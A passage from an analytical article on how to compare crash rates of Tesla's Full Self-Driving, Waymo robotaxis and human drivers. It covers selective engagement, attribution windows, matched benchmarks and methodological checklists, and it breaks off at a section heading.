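Tesla says it chose the tow-away sample because the federal sample of police-reported crashes is a worse match, since about 72% of those crashes involve only property damage, and the database of fatal crashes is too narrow. That is a reasonable case for using the tow-away sample, but it doesn't justify counting the crashes in it that set off no airbag.

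Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years compared with 12.8 for all American vehicles, according to Reuters. Newer cars of most makes have automatic braking and blind-spot warnings. Benedetti warned that even the threefold figure doesn't mean FSD is three times as safe as the average driver.

Koopman also objected that Tesla hadn't explained what it meant by a highway. Interstates are the safest American roads and some rural state highways are among the most dangerous, so a loose definition could combine roads with very different risks. The dashboard largely resolves this, at least for its own figures, by defining highways as limited-access motorways and freeways and listing other road classes separately.

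The split of the US average into highway and non-highway rates remains a problem. The federal sources have no breakdown that matches Tesla's, so the split comes from Tesla's own manually driven cars, like the ratio of 2.97 applied to Autopilot above. It therefore can't serve as an independent check on Tesla's data, and the separate highway and city comparisons with the average American add only the overall national rate to the comparison between Teslas. Tesla estimates the national rate of minor collisions by a similar method, from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own cars.

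### Easier miles on the same kind of road

None of those errors affects the comparison between Teslas, but selective engagement does. Koopman argues that drivers are more likely to use FSD on miles that suit it, and gives the example of sun glare. FSD reportedly turns off when the sun blinds its cameras, and glare is dangerous for people too, so the human has to drive during some of the most dangerous minutes of the trip. Reuters cites research finding that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Tesla's manual warns that rain, snow, fog, low light and direct sun can significantly degrade FSD's performance, which gives a careful owner good reason to switch it off.

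In its European filing, Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It says readers should treat the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". On its public safety page, however, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

An example with invented numbers gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that on every class of road, hard conditions such as rain, darkness and heavy traffic are five times as dangerous as easy ones, and that they make up 30% of manual miles but 15% of FSD miles. Even if FSD had no effect on safety, manual driving would have a crash rate 1.4 times as high. That would account for a good part of the twofold difference that remains after adjusting for road class. To account for all of it, hard conditions would have to make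 up less than 3% of FSD miles, which seems very low for a system that people use at night and in traffic. However, FSD and manual miles also differ in ways other than driving conditions.

Owners who use FSD may differ from those who don't. Koopman divided the 6.4 billion miles driven on FSD by the roughly 2.9 million American cars equipped with it and got about 2,200 miles per car, apparently over the car's lifetime. So either many owners hardly use it or most use it for a small part of their driving. Those who pay for it may be older, richer or more cautious, and may live where the roads are better. The cars may differ too, because the dashboard's FSD figures come only from cars with Hardware 4, while its manual group covers Teslas with active safety features more generally, including older cars.

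In one study in the filing, Tesla did control for the owner and the hardware, by comparing lane changes made in October and November 2025 by Hardware 4 cars whose owners had all enabled FSD. On highways, cars using FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, a rate 99% lower than the 528 in 106 million manual lane changes. In the fleet as a whole, FSD's rate of minor collisions on highways was only 52% lower.

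If the gap existed only because FSD owners are safer drivers, comparing them with themselves should have narrowed it. Perhaps FSD is especially good at changing lanes. Or perhaps owners who have FSD available but change lanes by hand often do so in difficult situations, such as when an exit is coming up fast, there is little space between cars, or the software has hesitated. Matching on the owner removes differences between drivers, but it can make differences in the situations they face more important. Tesla could test this by separating manual lane changes made just after a takeover from those made on trips without FSD.

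### Taking over just before a crash

Drivers also choose when to switch FSD off, and if one takes over just before impact, the crash can be counted as human driving. To limit this, Tesla uses the same rule it used for Autopilot and counts a crash as FSD's if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla chose this rule because a driver needs time to recognise a hazard and take control, and it also covers cases in which the system shuts itself off. NHTSA's Standing General Order uses a 30-second window. Koopman argues that people can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so a longer window would probably include more crashes to which FSD contributed.

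According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 left the road and hit a house in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 after the driver had engaged FSD. Data from the car indicated that the driver had also intervened manually before the crash. The timing of such an intervention matters because labelling the crash "FSD on" or "FSD off" doesn't establish what part the system and the driver each played.

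An invented example shows how much the window can change a comparison. Drivers cover 100 million miles with FSD on and 100 million by hand, on the same mix of roads. They have 60 crashes.

| When FSD was last on (invented) | Crashes | Danger arose while FSD was driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At impact | 12 | 12 |
| Up to 5 seconds before | 8 | 7 |
| 5 to 30 seconds before | 10 | 4 |
| Earlier, or not at all | 30 | 0 |

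The analyst can count these crashes in several ways.

| Rule | FSD crashes | Manual crashes | Manual rate ÷ FSD rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSD on at impact | 12 | 48 | 4.0 |
| 5-second window | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 30-second window | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Where the danger arose | 23 | 37 | 1.6 |

FSD's advantage ranges from fourfold to none across the rows, even though the driving is the same in each. Moving a crash from one column to the other raises one rate and lowers the other, so a modest number of late takeovers has a large effect on the ratio.

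In the example, the 5-second rule makes FSD look safer than it is, and the 30-second rule makes it look more dangerous. The longer window adds four crashes that began under FSD, perhaps because it had put the car in the wrong lane before a junction and the driver spent ten seconds trying to get out. But it also adds six crashes that FSD had nothing to do with. Most takeovers aren't emergencies. People switch FSD off to park or leave a freeway, and sometimes then have an ordinary accident.

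An analyst can estimate how many such coincidences to expect. Suppose the drivers in the example take over once every five miles, or 20 million times, and cover a quarter of a mile between the fifth and the thirtieth second after each takeover, for a total of 5 million miles of manual driving. At roughly the ordinary manual rate of 0.4 crashes per million miles, about two crashes would happen in this period by chance. If exits and car parks are three times as dangerous as other driving, the number is about six. Tesla has the data to make the same calculation, and could publish its crash counts at 0, 5, 10 and 30 seconds together with the number of takeovers. Readers could then see whether crashes cluster just after FSD disengages.

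NHTSA uses a 30-second window to determine which crashes a company has to report, so that the agency can look for defects. For that purpose, catching too many crashes is better than missing some, so the same window isn't necessarily right for a safety comparison. A fair comparison of crash rates needs an estimate of how many crashes in the window would have happened anyway.

### Following whole trips

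The length of the window is only part of the problem, because drivers also turn FSD on and off during a trip in response to danger. For example, a driver starts on an empty freeway with FSD on, takes over at roadworks, and switches it back on afterwards. The roadworks are a confounder that appears in the middle of the trip.

Adjusting the comparison for how dangerous the situation was at the moment of takeover works for hazards that would have been there whoever was driving, such as roadworks, but not for those FSD created. If FSD follows the car ahead too closely and the driver has to take over, comparing that moment only with equally dangerous moments in manual driving would miss part of the harm FSD caused, because it ignores how the danger arose.

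Analysing whole trips avoids this. The analyst classes each trip by whether the driver used FSD at any point and counts every crash until the car is parked, whoever was steering, so there is no window to choose. Suppose that in the invented example, trips with some FSD use cover 150 million miles, 100 million with it on and 50 million with it off. These trips include all 30 crashes within the 30-second window and 12 of the others, a total of 42, or 0.28 per million miles. Trips without FSD cover the remaining 50 million miles and have 18 crashes, or 0.36 per million miles. The crash rate is therefore 22% lower on trips with some FSD use.

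Unlike the earlier ratios, the 22% measures the effect of making a trip with FSD as people really use it, including takeovers, which is arguably what an owner wants to know. Any confusion or loss of attention that carries over into the manual part of the trip also counts against FSD.

Comparing whole trips doesn't remove the bias from drivers choosing at the start whether to use FSD. They may prefer it for long freeway journeys and leave it off for the school run, so the analyst still has to standardise for road type and other conditions. A trip is also wrongly counted as manual if the driver intends to use FSD but crashes in the first minute, before switching it on. Classing trips by the mode in use at a fixed early point, such as the end of the first mile, and counting only crashes after that point would avoid this problem.

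Even then, the result would measure the car and its supervisor together. On Tesla's fixed test routes in six European cities, trained safety drivers stepped in during about 1% of some 233,000 scenario tests, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events. Former Tesla workers told Reuters they had seen clips of owners taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Supervision is meant to include such rescues, so it is fair to include them in the system's record, but they make that record a poor forecast for a Tesla with nobody at the wheel.

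### More city miles

Changes in how owners use FSD can also distort the trend in its safety figures. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report.

Tesla's other figures fit the first number and the direction of the change. In the dashboard, the non-highway share was 32% in 2024 and 37% in the first ten months of 2025. *Tesla Reveals Supervised FSD Has Driven Over 8.2 Billion Miles* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that the company's site in February 2026 showed more than 3 billion city miles out of 8.2 billion, or about 37%. The 42% comes from Motorhead's reading of the October report and is plausible. If it is a share of all the miles ever driven on FSD, as the February figure was, the share among recent miles must be higher.

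A shift toward non-highway miles lowers the pooled miles per major collision even if FSD drives as well as before. In the dashboard's 2025 data, FSD had 0.118 major collisions per million highway miles and 0.340 per million non-highway miles. With 36% of miles off the highway, the pooled rate is 0.64 × 0.118 + 0.36 × 0.340, or one major collision per 5.1 million miles. With 42% off the highway and the same rate on each kind of road, it is one per 4.7 million, about 6% fewer miles per collision.

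Motorhead reads the recent crash reports as a sign that FSD is deteriorating. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance rose by 186% off the highway, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. But FSD's mileage was also growing fast, from about 14 million miles a day at the start of 2026 to 29 million by late April, according to Electrek. Telling whether the roads, the amount of driving or the software changed would require mileage for the same period and road types, which the crash reports don't include.

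### What regulators can see

NHTSA's crash reports don't include mileage, which also hampers research on driverless cars. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo ask companies to release mileage in enough detail to account for where and when the cars drove. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using benchmarks matched to the places where the cars operate.

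Tesla also withholds details of its crashes from the public by claiming they are confidential business information. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, and reported that the public had never connected the fatal ones with Autopilot or FSD. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified further deaths in records that were still redacted. Because mileage is growing so fast, one would expect a record monthly count even from a system that was slowly improving.

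Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up these complaints in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They asked whether the agency had ever tested Tesla's safety claims, what it thought of the five-second window and why it allowed the redactions, and set a deadline of 6 July. They also urged it to require mileage, road type, operating conditions and the data behind any public safety claim. The letter quotes NHTSA's caution that its crash data are not adjusted for exposure, and adds that the agency had recently described the order as a way to spot defects early, not to rank companies. When Reuters asked about Tesla's claims in May, NHTSA referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

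Senator Markey's AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January 2026, would make companies report mileage, according to a press release from his office (2026). With mileage alone, regulators could calculate only a pooled crash rate. To correct for selective engagement, they would need the mileage broken down by road and conditions, both with the system on and with it off.

European regulators have seen more of Tesla's data. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026, and four other EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate over the next two months. Tesla says it spent several months auditing its North American crash data with RDW, checking for duplicates and confirming which mode each car was in. Even if such an audit shows that the counts are right, it can't show that the FSD miles and the manual miles were equally difficult.

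RDW also reviewed 1.8 million km of data and did more than 1,000 test runs of its own over 3,000 hours, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026). Its analysis of a further 24 million km of customer driving continued until mid-June, so at least part of it came after the approval. Test runs avoid one form of selection because the tester, not the owner, decides where the car goes, but there were far too few to measure the rate of serious crashes.

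Meanwhile, Tesla was showing European officials the weaker of its comparisons. Reuters obtained correspondence with regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, and *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a slide in which Tesla claimed that cars on FSD go more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. The comparison with manually driven Teslas would have been more useful to the regulators.

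Tesla has since published a comparison for Europe, ahead of a vote on EU-wide approval scheduled for 6 October. From April to August 2026, customers in the five countries had 12 crashes in 102.1 million km with FSD, against 627 in 1,295.7 million km of manual driving. Tesla's figure of 4.1 times fewer crashes pools all roads. Alvarez gives separate counts for highways and other roads, and if manual driving had the same mix of the two as FSD driving, the ratio would be about 3.4. With only 12 FSD crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 1.9 to 6.5 around that ratio. In July, with less data, Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer crashes.

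### The same driver on the same road

Tesla could estimate the effect of FSD much more accurately by comparing drivers with themselves. Many owners drive the same road at the same hour on different days, sometimes with FSD on and sometimes with it off. An analyst would group the driving by driver, car, stretch of road and time of day, and keep only the groups that include driving both with and without FSD. Comparing crashes per mile within each group removes the differences between owners, cars and roads, and most of the differences between times of day.

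Almost no cell would contain a crash, so the comparison would have to add up crashes across millions of cells, weighting the manual miles in each cell to match the FSD miles. Tesla counted 382 major collisions with FSD in the first ten months of 2025. If only a third of the FSD mileage had a manual match, about 127 of those collisions would remain, which appears to be easily enough to detect a halving of the crash rate.

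To deal with takeovers, the analyst would classify each pass by whether FSD was on when the car entered the stretch, and count any crash within the stretch under that mode, even if the other mode was in use by then. A crash after a last-second takeover would then still count as an FSD crash. The stretches would need to be a few miles long so that a driver who saw trouble ahead couldn't switch FSD off before entering the stretch where the crash happened.

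Some selection bias would remain, because the same commuter may leave FSD off on a rainy morning or turn it on when tired. Weather records would help account for rain, but tiredness is harder to account for and could bias the result against FSD. Tesla says it can't yet sort its fleet-wide data by weather, traffic or time of day. But it already sorts miles by road class, driving mode and date, and in the lane-change study it identified owners who had enabled FSD, so it seems to have most of the data the comparison needs.

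## Waymo robotaxis against human drivers on the same streets

With driverless cars, the company, rather than the person in the car, chooses most of the conditions in which the software drives. In mid-2024, Waymo's operating domain covered nearly all non-freeway roads with speed limits up to 50 mph, and its cars stopped driving only in the worst rain, fog and blowing sand. Within those limits, passengers choose where the cars go.

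Waymo at first picked easy streets in San Francisco, but its commercial service later concentrated on the parts of the city where people crash most. From then on, comparing its cars with the county average for human drivers made them look worse than they were.

### A human crash rate for each square kilometre

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out a matched benchmark for three counties: San Francisco, Los Angeles, and Maricopa in Arizona, which includes Phoenix. All five authors worked at Waymo. Earlier comparisons had used county averages, which treat a mile downtown and a mile in a quiet suburb as equally dangerous. The new method has five steps:

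1. Take the crashes that police recorded in 2022, and keep the passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways.
2. Divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and place each crash in its cell.
3. Estimate how far people drove in each cell from federal traffic counts, splitting any road that crosses several cells according to its length in each.
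4. Divide crashes by miles to get a human crash rate for each cell.
5. Average those rates, weighting each cell by the miles that Waymo's driverless cars drove there.

As a formula:

matched benchmark = sum over cells of (Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

An invented county with two cells shows what the weighting does.

| Invented county | Human miles | Human crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi miles |
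| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential cell | 80 million | 240 | 3.0 | 1 million |
| Downtown cell | 20 million | 160 | 8.0 | 3 million |
| Whole county | 100 million | 400 | 4.0 | 4 million |

The matched benchmark is (1 × 3.0 + 3 × 8.0) ÷ 4 = 6.75 crashes per million miles, which is 69% above the county average. If the robotaxis crash half as often as people in both cells, their overall rate is about 3.4, which is half the matched benchmark but only 16% below the county average.

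### How the county average misled

Chen and colleagues applied the method to the 21.9 million driverless miles that Waymo had covered in the three counties by the end of June 2024. The table shows how much the matching raised or lowered the human crash rate.

| Change in the human crash rate | San Francisco | Maricopa | Los Angeles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crashes | +38% | +14% | +21% |
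| Crashes with any reported injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | +32% | +12% | +24% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Fatal crashes | +10% | +16% | −7% |

In San Francisco, the human rate of police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles when adjusted to match where Waymo drove. Waymo drove more in commercial districts and on the routes between dense neighbourhoods, while people drove more in residential areas. The figures for fatal crashes are uncertain because there were few such crashes to map. In Los Angeles, neither of the two most severe crash categories shows a clear change.

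The correction also changed as the service grew. Waymo drove its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco mainly in the Sunset, a southwestern district where people crash less than elsewhere in the city, and the matched benchmark was then below the county average. Waymo later expanded towards the busy northeast, and Scanlon and colleagues put the benchmark at more than 30% above the county rate after the commercial launch. The change was milder in Arizona. The police-reported benchmark was only 1% above the county average for an early fleet of Chrysler minivans, which drove 909,000 miles in the suburb of Chandler, and 14% above it for the Jaguars that later covered a wider area, including central Phoenix.

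A comparison with the county average would therefore have made Waymo look safer than it was in early testing and less safe than it was later. In the invented county, a robotaxi fleet that crashed half as often as people in each cell would look 56% safer than the average driver if it did 90% of its driving in the residential cell, but only 16% safer if it did three quarters of its driving downtown.

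### Late nights and weekends

The federal traffic counts are annual averages, so Chen and colleagues couldn't match human driving to Waymo's by both place and hour. They made a separate adjustment for time of day, in San Francisco only, using the county transport authority's estimates of traffic in 2016. Waymo's cars did 41% of their driving between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% for human drivers, and police-reported crashes in those hours were 25% more frequent per mile than the daily average. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's hours raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes, 5% for injury crashes, 16% for airbag crashes and 12% for serious injuries. It lowered the benchmark for fatal crashes by 2%, with a wide margin of error.

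In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later used better data, combining county records with detailed traffic volumes from the traffic data company Inrix. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 am, at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Matching on place, hour and day together raised the human benchmark to 1.41–1.71 times the plain average. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over 127 million driverless miles.

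Working backwards, the 82% reduction in crashes would have been between 69% and 75% without matching. Waymo would have come out well ahead either way. The correction mainly changes its remaining crash rate, from 25–31% of the human rate to 18%.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. The main obstacle was that companies had to report far more minor crashes than people do. Until mid-2025, the federal reporting order required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable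 person would have told the police about it if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known name.

After removing duplicates, incidents on private property and incidents that weren't crashes, the researchers had 736 cases from all companies. They judged that 22% were or might be reportable, and Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. Only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail to calculate a rate, so the comparison excludes other companies.

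| 2021–2024, freeways excluded | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
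| All four | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure means very little. Two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. (The institute's news release, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4%, which is what the unrounded rates produce.)

The bottom row pools the four cities, but Waymo and human drivers divide their miles among them differently. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles and a tenth of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's miles there gives 3.84 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 67% lower than that, so the difference in city mix hardly affects the comparison.

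The judgements about reportability matter much more. The researchers were sure that 25 of the 64 crashes were reportable and marked the other 39 "maybe". Counting only the 25 would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below that of human drivers. The federal reports mention police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers coded as not reportable, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the definite ones. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. But they coded 308 of Waymo's driverless crashes as not reportable. If the same percentages hold for Waymo, police were involved in about 83 of its driverless crashes, which would put its rate 59% below the human one. That reduction is likely to be too low, because police involvement isn't the same as a police report and a robotaxi at the roadside probably attracts more official attention than an ordinary car.

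The study compared Waymo and human driving in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, but didn't match them by neighbourhood, hour or type of vehicle. This matters most in San Francisco, where the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove almost entirely within the city. If the human rate of 2.40 were raised, for example, by the 38% that Chen and colleagues found for police-reported crashes, it would be 3.31, and Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 53% lower instead of 35%.

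The 38% correction is probably still too small, because it adjusts a benchmark from the county average to Waymo's streets, and Teoh and colleagues started from a much wider area. Chen and colleagues' figures for the county were 5.86 before matching and 8.08 after it, and Waymo's 1.56 is 81% below the matched figure. The 81% is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different years and mileage sources. Still, San Francisco's modest 35% figure seems to come more from the comparison area than from the driving.

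### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo publishes regular updates that use the cell method. In the latest, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the matched benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Matched benchmark | Difference |
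| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but, because its benchmark is so high, 54% of the crashes that human drivers would have had. Without it, the reduction is about 73%. The benchmark also changes as the service does. In Waymo's figures for the period to December 2025, the San Francisco benchmark was 7.47 crashes per million miles. It fell to 6.71 over the next six months, as Waymo drove another 29 million miles in the Bay Area. The fall may mean that more of its trips went to quieter districts.

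Waymo also raises the human injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes, assuming from a national estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. The true share may differ from city to city. Without this adjustment, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the figures for airbags and serious injuries, so those comparisons understate its advantage if human drivers leave some of those crashes unreported.

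Robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are down by as much as injury crashes, which is a good answer to the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the result.

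Waymo's researchers developed much of the method behind these numbers, and the company supplies the mileage. But the crash counts come from federal reports, and anyone can download Waymo's mileage by cell and recalculate the benchmarks. The IIHS analysis, which used a different method and a cruder match, found a difference in the same direction and of roughly the same size.

All these rates are per mile, so they estimate the effect where used, not the effect of having the service available. If a robotaxi drives two miles, one of them empty, to replace one mile in a private car, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per trip. By Waymo's own injury figures, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced without increasing injuries, but a ride that replaces a walk or a train journey adds some risk of a crash from its first mile. Waymo's argument that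 its service would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause more crashes overall therefore isn't quite the right test.

### What the matching leaves out

Waymo records where each of its cars is at every moment, so nearly all the missing data are about human drivers. In its regular updates, Waymo matches human and robotaxi driving by place but still not by hour, because the public data on human mileage don't include the time of day. If the later time-of-day study is right, the published reductions in crash rates are slightly too small as a result.

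Nobody has human mileage by weather at this level of detail either. Waymo suspends driving in the worst weather, but people keep driving, and their crashes stay in the benchmark. This favours Waymo, though probably not by much, since Chen and colleagues report that such weather is relatively rare in the three counties.

Differences can also remain inside a cell. A robotaxi that always avoided a district's worst junction would still be compared with drivers who use it. Because the federal counts leave out many local roads, the analysts have to use fairly large cells, which tend to pull the matched benchmark back towards the county average. In the IIHS data, roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less account for 48% of Waymo's crashes and only 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo and human drivers use different kinds of street. Without mileage by speed limit, it's impossible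 to say how that affects the comparison.

The benchmark also averages over all human drivers and cars, including drunk drivers and old cars. This is appropriate for estimating how Waymo affects current crash rates. For a comparison with newer cars, Waymo cites work with the reinsurer Swiss Re on insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than all human-driven vehicles and 86% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years. For injury claims the reductions were 92% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

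### Estimating risk without mileage

Most robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage. A method called *induced exposure* tries to do without it by using one type of crash as a stand-in. Researchers who wanted to know whether automatic braking prevents collisions with pedestrians, for example, counted how often the same cars were hit from behind. Being hit from behind should depend mainly on how much a car is on the road, and automatic braking shouldn't affect it. The calculation is:

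relative crash rate = (crashes of interest ÷ times hit from behind, for equipped cars) ÷ (the same ratio for other cars)

Scanlon and colleagues consider this probably unsuitable for driverless cars. Automatic braking affects a few kinds of crash, but a driverless system controls everything the car does, including how it slows down and where it stops, so it's hard to name a type of crash it doesn't affect. Even for automatic braking, the assumption that some types of crash are unaffected is doubtful, because a large study that used actual mileage data found that equipped cars may be hit from behind slightly less often.

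The IIHS data include mileage, so they can be used to test induced exposure directly. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes, or 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers. If the mileage were unknown, induced exposure would use these crashes in its place. Waymo had 4.9 reportable crashes for each time it was hit from behind, and human drivers had 9.3, so this method would put Waymo's crash rate 47% below the human rate. The actual mileage puts it 68% below. With only 13 crashes, the 40% difference could be due to chance, but the example shows that an error in the substitute for mileage carries over directly into the result.

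Jang used the method more narrowly, but applied it to every company that files federal reports. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1. Without Waymo's crashes, the driverless ratio was 0.14, but with a range from 0 to 0.45. Abrupt braking could also lower the ratio, by causing driverless cars to be hit more often without any improvement in how they follow other cars. The IIHS figures are evidence against this for Waymo, whose cars were hit less often per mile.

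Jang also compared the mix of crash types. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers (0.23 to 0.46 times the human share), as did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). These shares don't show how often driverless cars crash because, as Jang acknowledges, doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

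Language models can misread crash reports. Jang had one classify the companies' written descriptions of crashes. Of the 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, the model classified only 7 that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the companies' wording, and used the coded contact points for the rear-end ratio instead.

### The RAVE checklist

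Mistakes in comparisons like these are common enough that in 2025 researchers from universities, developers, insurers and safety institutes published a checklist for avoiding them, the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. It covers a study's quality, transparency and interpretation of results, and has since prompted work on an international standard. Its authors include Waymo staff as well as Teoh and Kidd of IIHS, so the people who did the outside check on Waymo had already agreed with the company on what a good study looks like.

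According to Scanlon and colleagues, the most important requirements are that a comparison count the same kind of crash for both sides and that both have driven in comparable conditions. Tesla's "US average" fails the first requirement because it compares airbag crashes with crashes that needed a tow truck. Many studies of robotaxis have failed the second by comparing a fleet in one or two cities with national statistics.

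A fair comparison must also use the same unit for robotaxis and human drivers. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, but official statistics often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure makes it look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

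The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, which Tesla prefers. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash reduces crashes per mile by 25%, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 reduces them by 50%, even though the two improvements look equal in miles per crash.

### Freeways and new cities

Waymo has started to drive on freeways, but its results to June 2026 cover only surface streets. The company says its freeway mileage is too limited for a statistical comparison and promises separate results once it has enough. In August 2026 it was still preparing for driverless testing on freeways in Dallas. Waymo's researchers have already published human crash rates for freeways, which makes it harder to pick a flattering benchmark after the results are known.

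It is right to analyze freeways and surface streets separately, because adding the safer freeway miles while keeping a surface-street benchmark would exaggerate Waymo's advantage. An 82% reduction on city streets also doesn't measure how the cars handle freeway driving, such as merging at 65 mph.

New cities raise the same problem of overlap. By the summer of 2026, Waymo had opened its service to the public in Dallas and Houston and was preparing to go driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. The cities in its published record get hardly any snow, so any crash rate for Denver's snowy winters is a forecast based on driving in other conditions.

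Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tried to measure how uncertain such forecasts are for an insurer who must set a price before the cars have driven in a new city. Jang trained a model on 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in four cities, giving more weight to cities whose streets resemble those of the new one. The model's 95% range was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver, 0.14 to 8.3 for Boston, and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami.

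The central forecasts, at about 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, look too low, since the four cities in the data had rates between 2.9 and 10.2. The forecasts apparently omit the model's adjustment for Waymo's main software version, which multiplies the crash rate by about six. The width of the forecast ranges is more informative. Jang tested the method by predicting each of the four cities from the other three. Assuming one rate for all cities worked badly, but weighting cities by similarity worked no better than treating them as unrelated draws from a common distribution. Jang estimates from simulations that it would take records from about twelve cities to tell reliably whether using the similarity between cities improves predictions at all.

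## Crash records of cars with and without partial automation

American insurers call Level 2 driver assistance *partial automation*. Unlike robotaxi companies, which know which miles their software drove, researchers who study these systems through police reports usually can't tell whether the system was on. They therefore compare all the crashes of cars that have it with all the crashes of similar cars that don't. This estimates the effect of having the system available, whether or not it was on.

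Clinical trials rely on the same logic. In an *intention-to-treat* analysis, researchers compare all the patients they offered a drug, including those who didn't take it, with all the patients they didn't offer it to. Patients who take their drugs tend to differ from those who don't, and including everyone keeps that difference from biasing the comparison.

A comparison of cars with and without partial automation counts every mile and crash of the equipped cars, whether or not the system was on. It therefore avoids the bias from drivers choosing when to switch the system on and when to take over, which complicates Tesla's FSD figures.

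But car buyers choose their own equipment, whereas a trial assigns the offer at random. Selection therefore happens when people buy the car rather than when they decide to turn the system on, and people who pay for the better trim may drive differently from those who don't.

### How low use dilutes the effect

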